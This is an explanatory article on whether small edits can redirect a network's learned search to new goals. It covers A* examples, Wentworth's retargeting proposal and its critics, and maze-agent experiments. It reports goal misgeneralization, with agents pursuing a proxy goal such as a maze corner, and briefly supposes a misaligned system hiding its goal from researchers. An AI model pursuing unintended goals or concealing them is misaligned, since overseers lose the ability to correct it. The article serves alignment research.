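# Retargeting learned search: can small edits point a network's planning at new goals?

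## What is a learned search, and what would it mean to retarget it?

Retargeting a learned search means changing the goal that a trained neural network plans towards while leaving its planning skill intact. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. It rests on a guess that training sometimes gives capable networks a general procedure for finding plans, and that this procedure takes its goal from a specific place inside the network, much as route-finding software takes a destination. If so, anyone who found that place could change the goal with a small edit.

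People who discuss retargeting tend to conflate three claims. The first is that an experimenter's edit changed where a network's behaviour leads. An edit can do this without affecting any search, since many networks act well without searching. The second, stronger claim is that the edit redirected a search. The third is that ordinary training would make the same change, which is a further claim because nobody chooses by hand which weights training alters.

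### Networks and the ways of changing them

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers of simple units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a network's weights as the strengths of the connections between units, which training adjusts when the network makes mistakes. The weights stay fixed after training. Activations are the numbers the units compute while the network processes a particular input, so they differ from input to input.

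An experimenter can therefore change a network's behaviour by changing its weights or its activations. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) defines fine-tuning as shifting the weights of a trained network by training it further on data for a specific task. The change applies to every later input. Activation steering alters activations during a run and leaves the weights alone, so the experimenter can switch it on or off and adjust its strength. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual method. The experimenter runs the network on examples of a wanted behaviour and examples of an unwanted one, averages the activations at some layer for each set, and subtracts one average from the other to get a steering vector, *v*. In later runs, the experimenter replaces the activations *h* at that layer with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the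 strength of the steering.

Steering of this kind has changed how readily language models refuse requests, among other things. But Barez and colleagues warn that successful steering does not explain the mechanism, because one vector may disturb several features at once or produce the wanted behaviour through a pathway the experimenter had not considered. Success is evidence that the edited activations influence the behaviour, but this is not enough to show that a search has a new goal.

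Researchers also read activations without changing them. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of activations to detect whether some information is present, such as whether the king is safe in a chess position. A probe can succeed for the wrong reason. *Searching for Search*, a 2022 essay on finding search inside networks, notes that probes that recovered "king safety" from AlphaZero, a chess-playing network, might have picked up the number of pieces on the board, which correlates with king safety. Even a probe that detects the right thing shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it.

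Networks also differ in what their training rewards. A policy is a network that maps what an agent observes to probabilities over its possible actions. In reinforcement learning, developers train a policy by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones, so actions that lead to reward become more probable. A predictor is a network trained to assign accurate probabilities to data, such as the next word of a text or the next move in someone else's recorded game.

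A policy and a predictor can look identical from outside because their outputs can take the same form. Suppose one network earns reward for reaching the cheese in a maze, while another learns to predict the moves of a clumsy mouse from recordings in which it takes the wrong turn half the time. Both networks output probabilities for up, down, left and right. At the junction, a good policy gives nearly all the probability to the correct turn, while a good predictor splits it evenly between the correct turn and the wrong one. Large language models usually go through both kinds of training, since developers first train them to predict enormous amounts of text and then often refine them with rewards.

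### A search in a small maze

From here on, "search" means a computation that considers possible plans or subproblems and selects among them by how well they meet a goal. The standard example is A* (pronounced "A-star"), a route-finding algorithm from 1968.

An example maze has three columns, A to C, and three rows, 1 to 3, with row 1 at the top. The agent starts at A1, in the top left, and the goal is C1, in the top right. Squares B3 and C3 are solid. Walls separate B1 from C1 and B2, so B1 is a dead end. The agent moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right.

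For each square it reaches, A* adds the number of steps taken so far to an estimate of the steps still to go. The estimate here is the number of columns plus the number of rows between that square and the goal, which is how many steps away the goal would be if there were no walls. A* always continues from the square with the lowest total and stops when that square is the goal.

| Square | Total when the goal is C1 | Total when the goal is A3 |
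|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| A2 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| B2 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| A3 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| C2 | 3 + 1 = 4 | not reached |
| C1 | 4 + 0 = 4 | not reached |

With the goal at C1, the search tries B1 first because it looks close, but B1 is a dead end. The search then tries A2, which has the next lowest total, and continues through B2 and C2 to the goal, giving a four-step route. It never continues from A3, whose total of 6 is too high.

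If we change the goal to A3 and run the program again, the map, the rules for moving, and the procedure of adding two numbers and taking the lowest total all stay the same. The estimates change with the goal, so B1 and A2 swap theirs. This time the search skips the dead end and goes straight down in two steps. Changing one coordinate redirected the program without affecting how well it finds routes.

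The estimate is a heuristic, a rule that speeds up search or replaces it. The alignment researcher John Wentworth, posting as johnswentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, explains that one can produce such rules by ignoring some of a problem's constraints and solving the easier problem that remains. Ignore the walls of a maze, and the distance to the goal becomes a straight line. (On a grid without diagonal moves, it becomes the count of rows and columns used above.)

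A* also shows why the definition of search mentions subproblems. It finds the best way to A2, then to B2, and builds the full route from those pieces rather than listing complete routes and comparing them.

An agent could instead use a table of moves for the same maze, learned with the goal always at C1. The table gives "down" at A1, "right" at A2 and B2, and "up" at C2. An agent following it reaches the goal as quickly as A* does, with much less computation. But the table doesn't list C1 as a goal, so there is no stored goal to change. To make the agent go to A3 from anywhere, someone has to work out the new routes separately and rewrite the entries for most of the squares.

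A small edit to a table can send an agent to a new destination, as one would expect from a retargeted search. Changing the single entry at A2 from "right" to "down" makes an agent that starts at A1 walk to A3, but the same agent still heads for C1 if it starts at B2. Experimenters therefore need to test other starting points or other mazes to distinguish a retargeted search from an edited table.

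### Searches that nobody wrote

A learned search is one that a network learns to carry out through training, whereas a programmer writes the code for a search like A*. *Searching for Search* notes that this makes it much harder to find the target, the goal that the search is currently directed at. In A*, the target is a coordinate. In Monte Carlo tree search, a method common in game-playing programs, it is a function that scores positions. Nobody has a comparable description of what a target inside a learned search would look like or how it would connect to the rest of the computation.

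The most ambitious version of the idea concerns general-purpose search, which Wentworth defines as a process that takes a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that achieves it or scores well on it. The process need not solve every problem. Humans are the guiding example, since they can usually work out how to run an unfamiliar errand.

In a comment on the post, Oliver Sourbut objected that the definition is too broad. A formula for fitting a line to data, for example, takes any set of points and returns the best line without comparing candidates. The objection seems right, and it is the reason to require that a search select among possibilities. A network that had only learned a good formula might also accept new goals, but finding such a formula would not show that the network plans.

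### What counts as retargeting

Definitions usually start from Alex Flint's 2020 essay *The ground of optimization*. Flint calls something an optimizing system if it tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from a wide range of starting points, and keeps doing so when disturbed. The system includes both the agent and its surroundings. It is retargetable if one can, "using only a microscopic perturbation", turn it into an optimizing system with a different set of targets.

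A robot that moves a vase to a chosen spot is easy to retarget, since changing a few memory registers will make it move the vase somewhere else. No microscopic change will generally do the same for a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley. Flint puts a tree between the two because it could grow leaves of a different shape, but only if someone altered the genetic code in all of its cells at once.

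Retargetability here means the degree to which a small change makes a system pursue a different target with its competence intact. A small edit with a large effect is not enough, since many small disturbances to the robot in Flint's essay would leave it inert. Flint's test is based on what the whole system does and doesn't require a search inside it, so passing the test doesn't by itself show that a network searches.

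A retargeted search may keep only part of its competence. In the comments under Wentworth's 2022 post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, one critic argued that retargeting an A* search means changing the heuristic as well as the goal, and that powerful heuristics are likely to be specific to one goal. Another pointed out that the chess program Stockfish could in principle search for ways to hold as many pawns as possible instead of winning, but its rules for spotting winning moves and its stored endgame solutions would then be useless. Wentworth replied that heuristics tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal, as distance does in a maze. Each description fits some programs. The maze estimate adapts to a new goal immediately because its formula takes the goal as an input, whereas much of Stockfish's skill is specific to winning.

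### Four things an edit may change

Suppose an agent in the small maze is looking for cheese, which is at C1. An experimenter edits something inside the agent, and it walks from A1 to A3 instead. At least four different changes could explain this.

1. The edit may have changed the agent's belief about where its goal lies. It still seeks cheese and now has the cheese down as being at A3. If it can look again and correct the mistake, it will turn round and go to C1.
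2. The edit may have changed the agent's choice among goals it already has. Perhaps training left it with a tendency to seek cheese and another to seek the bottom-left corner, and the edit tipped the balance. The experimenter can then send it to the corner or the cheese, but not to any square they like.
3. The edit may have changed the plan the agent is forming. Strike B2 from the squares under consideration, say, and the route through it disappears. The agent wanders off course this once, and returns to its old destination as soon as it plans afresh.
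4. The edit may have changed the standard by which the agent judges plans. A good plan used to be one that ended at the cheese, and now it is one that ends in the bottom row. This agent will head for the bottom row from other starting squares and in other mazes, with the cheese in full view.

Only a change of standard gives the agent a new goal, which is what people usually hope for or fear when they talk about retargeting. We can't tell which of the four occurred from seeing the agent walk to A3 once. In bare A*, the goal is just a coordinate, so belief and standard can't be separated. They can be separated once the goal is a description, such as "wherever the cheese is", and the agent has to work out which square fits it. The distinction matters for real experiments. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) partly redirected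 a trained agent by changing one of the activations that track the cheese, and such an activation might represent a belief or a goal.

### Why people care

One reason to retarget a learned search is the hope of setting an AI system's goal directly. Training shapes goals only indirectly, by rewarding behaviour, and a network may end up pursuing something its developers never intended. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth proposes finding the network's search and pointing it at the network's own concept of what the developers want. People would still have to decide which goal to put in, and Wentworth concedes that a slightly wrong choice could be disastrous in a superintelligent system.

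The other reason is a worry that searches that seem harmless could be repurposed. A network trained only to predict might run a search to work out, for instance, what a chess player will do next. It would forecast the move without trying to win the game. But if the search accepts goals as inputs, the network already has much of the machinery for pursuing a goal, and a small edit or a little more training might make it use that machinery to choose outputs for their effects.

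## Why might a trained network contain a search that accepts new goals, and why might it not?

A search that accepts new goals would be very useful to anyone hoping to edit a network's goal, but that usefulness doesn't make training more likely to produce one. John Wentworth argued in two posts in August 2022 that training probably would produce one. The first post proposed an alignment strategy that depends on such a search. It confused many readers, so Wentworth wrote the second to explain what sort of search the strategy needs and why a trained network might have one, starting with how people make plans.

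### How people plan

*What's General-Purpose Search* describes the job of Benito, who helps run the online forum LessWrong. Over a couple of years, Benito had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, moderate online debates and ship books abroad in time for Christmas, among many other things. He did most of these tasks only once, and still did a decent job. So human minds, at least, have something like general-purpose search.

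Wentworth thinks people usually plan by dealing with one constraint at a time, each of which rules out many plans. He thinks they seldom come up with complete plans and throw out the bad ones, which is how many readers had imagined search. For example, someone with a full calendar who needs groceries looks at the calendar first, because free time is scarce. Shops are everywhere, so the choice of shop can wait. Then they remember that frozen food has to go straight home, so they decide to shop at the end of the day, without ever comparing two complete shopping trips.

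Dividing a problem into independent parts can shrink the search enormously. Suppose a plan consists of 20 choices with ten options each, which makes 10²⁰ complete plans. If the choices fall into four independent groups of five, each group has only 10⁵ versions, and a planner can check all four groups in 400,000 steps. Real problems rarely divide so neatly. When Leon Lang, a reader, objected that solving the pieces still seems to take guesswork, Wentworth replied that guessing works fine on small subproblems and that most of the work is in reducing the big problem to small ones.

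To do that, a planner needs heuristics, such as "check the calendar first". Wentworth's main source of heuristics is problem relaxation, which means ignoring some constraints, as the maze search did to estimate distance. If the planner ignores everything about the shopping trip except time, it gets a short list of free evenings, and it then brings the other constraints back in. Relaxation can produce heuristics even for problems the planner has never met. Lang objected that "relax the problem" isn't a very clear instruction, since the planner has to know which constraints to drop, and this seems fair. Wentworth's post offers a partial answer, that the same few constraints tend to be the limiting ones again and again.

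This is also why Wentworth expects heuristics to depend more on the environment than on the goal. Checking the calendar first helps a busy person plan a meeting, a holiday or a workout, but it does little for someone with nothing to do all week. Physical laws, money and the hours in a day stay the same when the goal changes. If a network's heuristics are mostly of this kind, they will still work after someone changes its goal.

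### Why training might produce a general search

A recursive search calls itself on smaller versions of its problem. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can look for routes from Los Angeles to San Francisco or Sacramento and continue from there. Each smaller problem has its own destination, so the search has to accept a destination as an input, even if the traveller only ever wants to go to Seattle.

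Wentworth expects training to favour this arrangement because it is compact, since a network can store one procedure and reuse it. The idea comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. The small maze from the previous section, for example, has seven open squares, so a table of moves towards one fixed goal needs six entries, and a table that covers every possible goal needs 7 × 6 = 42. In a maze of 1,000 squares, the full table would need 999,000 entries, while A* would need only a bigger map and the same few lines of code.

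Wentworth expects training to favour compact solutions because a behaviour that depends on fewer weights leaves more weights free to vary, so more settings of the network produce it. If the weights were on-off switches, a behaviour that requires *k* switches to be in particular positions, and ignores the others, would occur in a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of all settings. One that needs 100 switches would then be 2⁵⁰ times, or about a quadrillion times, as common as one that needs 150. If training lands more or less at random among the settings that perform well, it will almost certainly land on the compact behaviour.

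In the maze, a table for a single goal needs only six entries, which makes it shorter than any search program. Search becomes more compact only when there are many problems to solve. Wentworth includes this condition in his argument, along with the condition that the network's architecture can express a search.

Thane Ruthenis, another alignment researcher, added a reason that Wentworth agreed the post had missed. Agents in the real world often face new situations, for which they can't have memorised the right response. If failure in those situations is fatal, agents without some general way of solving problems die out. Ruthenis calls this a direct pressure towards generality, not just a bias, and sees something similar in machine learning when developers avoid repeating training examples. The pressure is real, but it favours anything that copes with novelty, which could be search or a large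 stock of flexible heuristics.

### The proposal to retarget the search

The strategy in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* addresses inner alignment, the problem of making a trained AI system pursue the goal chosen for it and not some other goal that happened to produce good behaviour in training. Choosing a goal that would be good for the system to pursue is a separate problem, called outer alignment.

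Wentworth assumes that the network develops a general-purpose search and that it also develops an internal concept of something worth aiming at, such as human values or what the user intends. The second assumption relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that very different minds will arrive at many of the same concepts because of how the world is structured. Wentworth's yearly research update, *The Plan* (2025), illustrates the hypothesis with gas in a box. The molecules collide so chaotically that any small uncertainty about their motion soon grows until everything is unpredictable except a few quantities, such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume. A superintelligence or an alien would therefore have to predict the gas from those same quantities.

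Given both assumptions, the strategy has three steps:

1. Find the network's internal concept of the chosen alignment target.
2. Find its search process.
3. Rewire the search, or set its input, so that it aims at that concept.

Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a 2025 survey of AI safety research, describes the last step more mechanically. Researchers would find the components that work like a utility function (a function that scores outcomes) and replace the network's calls to them with calls to its own representation of the user's values.

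Wentworth claims that retargeting the search would eliminate the inner alignment problem, since people would set the goal directly instead of hoping that training had instilled it. That seems right if both assumptions hold and the edit reaches the goal, though the outer alignment problem would remain. Wentworth also expects complications in the first step, which may be more like writing a description in the network's internal language than picking a concept from a list. Wentworth guesses that "user intention" would be easier to write than "human values". People would probably also have to retarget the search repeatedly throughout training, starting when it was only half-formed, so that a misaligned system didn't emerge before they intervened.

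Wentworth suggests that if the assumptions fail, many rival alignment schemes would fail too. He also suggests that the system might not be dangerous in that case, since dangerous intelligence may require retargetable search. This second suggestion is optimistic, because a network with no search to retarget could still do a great deal of harm through thousands of well-tuned heuristics.

### How much of the work does the search do?

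Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, commented under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* that the systems people care about probably won't perform retargetable search. Shah's first reason was that assuming they will is a very specific claim about how intelligence works. Since we know little about how intelligence works, Shah considered the claim improbable to begin with, and found the arguments for it too weak to make it much more likely.

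Shah's second reason was the amount of computation required. A network limited to 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or even a million, but then most of its skill comes from whatever generates those plans. A rough calculation supports this. If plan quality follows a bell curve, the best of ten random plans will be about 1.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of a million about 4.9. Comparing 100,000 times as many plans therefore only triples the gain, whereas a better way of generating plans can raise the average itself.

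Changing how a search judges its options can have almost no useful effect if the old goal also shapes which options it proposes. Suppose a maze agent proposes ten routes, all towards the top-right corner where the cheese usually is, and picks the best. If an experimenter changes the standard to "ends in the bottom-left corner", the agent still chooses from those ten routes and picks whichever comes closest to the bottom left.

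Wentworth answered that Shah seemed to be picturing brute-force guessing, and that A* is a search too. Shah already knew about A*, and asked which of two designs Wentworth had in mind. In one, the whole system is a single search with one permanent goal. Shah saw no reason for such a search to stay general, since training could fill it with shortcuts that work only for that goal. In the other, the system uses search as a tool. Another part of the system determines what to search for, passes the problem to the search, and acts on the answer. But then that other part is the one that needs aligning, and it isn't obvious that anyone could retarget it.

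Wentworth meant something close to the tool design, in which the search itself chooses many of the subgoals. Shah then supposed that people could replace the part that picks goals with a fixed concept of human values and leave the system as capable as before. He asked why training wouldn't already have done the same thing with a fixed concept of reward.

Wentworth answered that the search needs to take goals as inputs to solve its subproblems, and that people should retarget only the "outermost call". In the shopping example, the outermost call is "get groceries". It calls the same search with the goal "find a free evening", and perhaps again with "find a shop near the office". If someone replaced "get groceries" with "return the library books", the search could still set its own subgoals. Overwriting the goal of every call would break the planning, because the call that should have found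 a free evening would return something else.

This explains why a system with one permanent goal might still contain a search that accepts many. It doesn't fully answer Shah's question, because training might still hard-wire the outermost call's goal and surround it with shortcuts that work only for that goal. It also means the experimenters' job is harder than the slogan makes it sound. If the same machinery handles every call, they have to find whatever marks one of them as outermost.

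Shah accepted that a learned program could plausibly have this structure, saw no strong reason why retargeting it would fail, and conceded that the argument from efficiency didn't clearly apply. But Shah expected real systems to be tuned much more closely to what they were trained on and to rely less on search.

### Would it work on a person?

Shah also asked whether someone who fully understood an adult's brain, and was able to edit it, could easily retarget that person's search. Shah expected not. Wentworth expected that they could, but thought the result would be very unlike a normal human, because the edited person would pursue one goal single-mindedly, while most people live mainly by habit and plan only occasionally.

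The same disagreement came up again, in more detail, in comments under *The Plan* from the end of 2025 onward. One commenter imagined a clever person alone on an island for 50 years, with plenty of food, and asked what small edit would keep that person working on a particular problem in number theory. The person would eventually wonder why they were doing it. An editor could try to remove the habit of asking such questions, but a mathematician needs that habit to decide which special cases and related problems deserve attention, so removing it would probably make them worse at the mathematics too. Implanting a passion for the problem would also be difficult, because a passion has to connect to other things the person knows and cares about, and for an unfamiliar problem those connections don't exist yet.

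Another commenter defended retargeting by pointing out that people can imagine wanting something quite different and make plans for it that are not much worse than their plans for what they actually want. So a person's ability to plan doesn't depend much on their goals, at least for a few minutes at a time. An edit that started this kind of thinking and kept it going indefinitely would redirect a great deal of planning ability.

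The critic agreed that people have a search that can work on a borrowed goal for ten minutes, but doubted that this shows a mind as a whole has a slot for its ultimate goal. A person's long-term values might consist of countless habits, principles and attachments that reassert themselves once the ten minutes are up. This seems to be the main disagreement. Wentworth's argument from recursion supports a search that accepts temporary goals, since subproblems are temporary, but retargeting a whole system permanently requires that the search's outermost goal also governs everything else the system does. After several hours of looking for a way to edit the islander, the critic became somewhat more hopeful about long-term retargeting towards well-defined research problems, but still found it unpromising overall.

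### Is search really the compact option?

The most direct challenge to the argument that training favours compact solutions is Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022). Gradient descent, the standard way of training networks, repeatedly nudges the weights in whatever direction reduces the error. Vendrov points out that compactness is usually measured by the length of the shortest program that does the job, which ignores how long the program takes to run. For example, the shortest program for sorting a list may be one that shuffles it at random until it happens to be in order.

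Human programmers like short programs because their time is scarce. Gradient descent works under a different limit. Vendrov describes it as adjusting a fixed computation of perhaps 50 sequential steps, each with 100 million multiplications and additions, with 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. The network has the same amount of computation whether it searches or not, so any it uses for search is unavailable for better heuristics. Vendrov guesses that training often produces a diffuse bundle of heuristics that humans have no good intuitions for.

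Vendrov also doubted the claim about free weights. On this view, training favours networks with a small norm, roughly meaning small weights overall, but a network with small weights needn't have a short description. And if most weights were free to vary, engineers should be able to shrink a model such as GPT-3 by a factor of 10 or 100. In practice, Vendrov said, they managed about a factor of two before performance fell sharply. Lucius Bushnaq, another researcher, thought that the two kinds of simplicity might turn out to be roughly equivalent, and that a factor of two did not count against the claim. In the picture of on-off switches, for example, a behaviour that leaves half of a billion switches free can shrink only by half, yet it is 2 to the power of 500 million times as common as a behaviour that needs every switch.

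A separate problem is that recursion saves space only if a network can run the same machinery repeatedly. Vendrov noted that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, lack the necessary loops. A transformer passes information once through a fixed stack of layers for each word or part of a word it produces, and each layer has its own weights. If training builds a search procedure in the tenth layer, it would have to build it again for the twentieth layer to use it. This objection has lost some force since 2022, because language models now often write out long chains of reasoning and read them back, which sends earlier results through the same layers again. But part of any such search then happens in written text, where people can change the goal without editing activations.

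Some of the dispute is about what counts as search. Vendrov calls a process search only to the extent that it evaluates many candidates, which excludes much of human problem-solving, where people may evaluate a few dozen. Wentworth counts any general method that takes a goal and returns a plan. The number of candidates matters little for retargeting, which depends on whether the process takes its goal as an input. A thermostat, for example, compares the room's temperature with a set temperature and turns the heating on or off. It considers no alternatives, but anyone can retarget it by turning a dial.

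Vendrov always accepted that training might produce search where there are few regularities to exploit, as when an agent has to solve randomly generated mazes. In response to Wentworth's second post, Vendrov called the existence of general methods for producing heuristics a strong argument and said it was now substantially more likely that networks would learn something like A*, but still rejected the argument from compactness.

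### A chess program with a new goal

Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, raised the previous section's objection that Stockfish's rules for winning and its tables of solved endgames would be useless if the goal were to keep as many pawns as possible.

In one chess endgame, for example, White has a king and a pawn one step from the far side of the board, where the pawn must become another piece. Black has only a king, too far away to interfere. If White wants to win, it should advance the pawn, turn it into a queen, and deliver checkmate a few moves later. The endgame table records that move. But if White wants to finish with as many pawns as possible, advancing is about the worst move on the board, because it gives up White's only pawn. Someone would have to recompute the table for this new goal, even though it was correct about winning.

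Much of Stockfish would survive. It would still have the rules for how the pieces move, and could still look ahead and compare the results. If an experimenter replaced its evaluation of positions with a simple count of White's pawns, it would start protecting those pawns at once. But it could protect them only from threats it found by looking ahead, and without good heuristics it couldn't look nearly as far. Suppose a typical position has about 30 legal moves, and good heuristics narrow these to three worth considering. Looking ten moves ahead, counting both players' moves, then means examining 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, positions. Without the heuristics, it means examining 30¹⁰, or about 590 trillion. If the retargeted program could examine only 59,000 positions, it could look only about three moves ahead. This is what Xu means by saying that heuristics multiply the speed of a search and don't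 merely add to it.

Xu concluded from this, more generally, that a network might have a concept of human values and still be bad at estimating how an action would affect them in the long run, because it had never needed to. Building that skill could take as much learning as the original one did.

Xu's other example, which compares random shuffling with quicksort (a standard sorting method), supports Wentworth's view more than Xu's. Ten items have 3.6 million possible orders, so random shuffling could take millions of attempts where quicksort needs a few dozen comparisons. Quicksort is specialised, but it can sort by height, price or surname, depending on the comparison rule the programmer supplies. It is fast because it uses structure that all sorting problems share, as Wentworth expects heuristics in general to do, whereas endgame tables use the structure of one goal. How well a learned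 search would survive retargeting depends on whether its heuristics are more like quicksort or more like endgame tables, and neither example shows which is true of a trained network.

Another commenter replied to Xu that the AI systems people worry about most will be general, because narrow ones would be less worrying. Xu answered that even general systems are much better at some things than others. Humans, for example, can in theory devote themselves to building large cubes of iron, but they are far better at seeking status. A retargeted AI might therefore lose to unmodified rivals. The commenter thought that people with good enough tools could retarget all the relevant systems, which would then serve human values inefficiently but well enough. Xu expected the efficiency gap to be too large for that under even moderate competition.

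### Can anyone point at the right concept?

Even if a search can be retargeted perfectly, the network's concept of the new goal may be a poor target. Training teaches a network its concepts only as precisely as its task requires. For example, a concept that fits what users want in every case the network has encountered might equally well stand for what users ask for, or for what they would approve of afterwards. These usually agree, so training may never have forced the network to separate them. If an experimenter points the search at this concept, the network could behave well until it learns enough to tell the meanings apart and settles on one of them.

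One critic compares pointing a search at a muddled concept to answering an eighteenth-century altruist who asks whether animals have souls in order to decide whether to eat meat. The altruist's concern is real, but the concept of a soul doesn't match anything in the world very well. A human can explain this and help the altruist ask a better question, while an edit to a network includes no step for clarifying the concept. The same critic suggests making the retargeting part of training, so that the network keeps refining the concept as it learns, but this requires people to have a good specification of the target themselves.

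The network may also lack the right concept for the new goal. Energy is a natural concept for any mind that studies gases, but a commenter on *The Plan* argued that "love" and "humour", and probably "consciousness", may be natural only for minds built like ours, because they depend on how those minds work. Another commenter replied that a system with a human-like mind is more likely to have such concepts, but that this doesn't make them easier to point at, and a good outcome requires pointing at them.

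A system that already has the wrong goal may also try to hide it, and researchers would then have to find the search and its target despite the system's efforts. The usual reply is to examine the network continuously from the start of training, before it can hide anything, though this would take a lot of resources. This fits Wentworth's own suggestion of retargeting throughout training, but it would require even more from the tools.

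Shah argued in 2022 that other alignment schemes can use weak interpretability tools. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and one could expose the other just by showing that neurons associated with making pathogens were active. But retargeting can't begin until someone has found both the search and the concept. Another commenter thought that finding them would be valuable even if nobody could edit them, since developers who saw a bad target could restart training and try to steer it towards a better one.

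Progress on such tools has been slower than many hoped. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained why his interpretability team at Google DeepMind had turned from fully reverse-engineering networks to methods that researchers can test on today's models. One reason was that simple activation steering had worked better than more complicated methods in Anthropic's work on a model's awareness that people were testing it. Researchers can evidently learn to edit a network before they understand how it works.

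### Who has changed their mind?

Wentworth has kept the proposal. In *The Plan* (2023), the hoped-for steps are to clear up basic confusions about agency and abstraction, look through an AI's concepts for a good target, and then retarget the search. The 2025 update repeats this outline as a typical plan among many possible ones. In between, Wentworth worked almost entirely on the theory of concepts. The update reports some mathematical progress on which features of the physical world minds should find natural, but says that how a network represents them is a much more open question.

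Shah's view hasn't changed much either. In late 2024, OpenAI released its o-series models, which reason at length before answering. A critic then suggested that their success made Shah's remark that search is inefficient look ironic. Shah stood by the remark, replying that getting better results by thinking longer is very different from having an explicitly represented goal that someone could swap for another. Shah seriously doubted that the first AI systems to transform the world would have such a goal, and was unsure about the superintelligent systems that might follow.

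Shah did agree that people would be able to retarget near-future systems easily by changing the prompt, as users do when they give a chatbot a new task, or by changing whatever evaluates the system's answers. If this kept working up to superintelligence, Shah would conclude that alignment had turned out not to be a problem. The proposal to edit a search from the inside is meant for systems that readily take instructions but pursue something else.

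## What happened when a maze-solving network's activations were edited?

In 2023, Mini and colleagues tried to redirect a trained network that steers a simulated mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. They found activations that track the cheese's position and overwrote them as the mouse moved. The mouse often went to the location they chose, but their control was weak in much of the maze.

### The network and its training

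Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) had already trained the network by reinforcement learning in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner of a randomly generated maze. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 10 and ends the run. Training took 200 million moves in 100,000 mazes, which ranged from 3×3 squares to 25×25. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route between any two squares.

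Before each move, the network receives a 64-by-64-pixel picture of the whole maze and outputs probabilities for five actions: up, down, left, right and staying put. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer computes each activation from a small patch of the layer before it, so its activations form grids that roughly preserve the layout of the maze. The network has no memory, so it computes each move from the current picture alone.

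Langosco and colleagues trained 15 of these networks, which differed in where the cheese could be during training. For network 1 it was always in the top-right corner, for network 2 it was somewhere in the top-right 2×2 squares, and so on up to 15×15. Mini and colleagues mostly studied network 5, which was trained with cheese only in the top-right 5×5 squares.

### Goal misgeneralization

If the cheese is always in the top-right corner, a mouse earns the same reward whether it is heading for the cheese or the corner, so training on that reward can't favor one goal over the other. Evan Hubinger suggested a navigation task of this kind in 2019. When Langosco and colleagues ran the experiment and then moved the cheese to random squares, the mouse went to the corner and ignored the cheese.

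This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one that training rewarded. In an ordinary failure, by contrast, the agent gets stuck or blunders about. Goal misgeneralization requires training varied enough to teach a real skill, because otherwise the agent tends to memorise sequences of moves. It also requires a proxy, such as a location, that goes together with the reward in training but not afterwards.

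The formal definition compares two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. One explanation is that the agent is pursuing some reward function *R*, and the other is that it is a mechanism with no goal. The probability of the path under the first explanation is

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | *R*) η(*R*),

where the sum covers all the reward functions under consideration and η(*R*) is how plausible each one was beforehand. A common choice makes p(τ | *R*) proportional to exp(*R*(τ)), so paths that collect more reward are more probable. A similar sum over goalless mechanisms gives p_device(τ). Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little of the intended reward and p_agent(τ) is greater than p_device(τ) on average. Like Flint's test for an optimizing system, this definition depends only on behaviour, so it can't distinguish a table of moves from an A* search.

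Langosco and colleagues found the same thing in CoinRun, a simple video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made this much less common. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result: an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find them anywhere. The maze agents needed more variety, and kept using the corner as a guide until the region that could contain cheese was quite large.

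*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilds the maze task to study a more systematic remedy. An adversary picks training mazes in which the agent falls far short of the best possible reward, so the agent trains more often on the rare mazes where the cheese is not in the corner.

It can be hard to predict which proxy an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained another maze agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which suggests that it had learned the colour rather than the shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* then trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version and found that they had learned to detect the goal through one colour channel of the image. Repeating the training with the same reward and procedure but a different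 random seed could change an agent's preference, so chance can affect which goal an agent seems to have.

### Cheese or corner?

Network 5's mouse is less consistent than the one that always went to the corner. In some mazes it goes to the cheese, and in others it passes the turn to the cheese and heads for the top right. Mini and colleagues concentrated on the "decision square", where the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner separate. They ran the network in 10,000 random mazes and discarded those that had no decision square or had the cheese in its old 5×5 region, which left 5,239 runs. Always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time.

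They then tried to predict its choice with logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, using three features of each maze:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

Together, the three distances predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of the mazes that the team had kept out of the fitting. The mouse was less likely to go to the cheese as any of these distances increased. So the choice depends on the maze, although the three distances remove only a little over a third of the errors made by always guessing the same outcome.

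The cheese's distance from the top-right corner provides most of the predictive power. Removing that feature reduces accuracy to 75.9%, while removing either of the other two lowers it by less than one percentage point. The mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese near the top right in one maze, but won't go two squares out of its way for cheese near the start in another.

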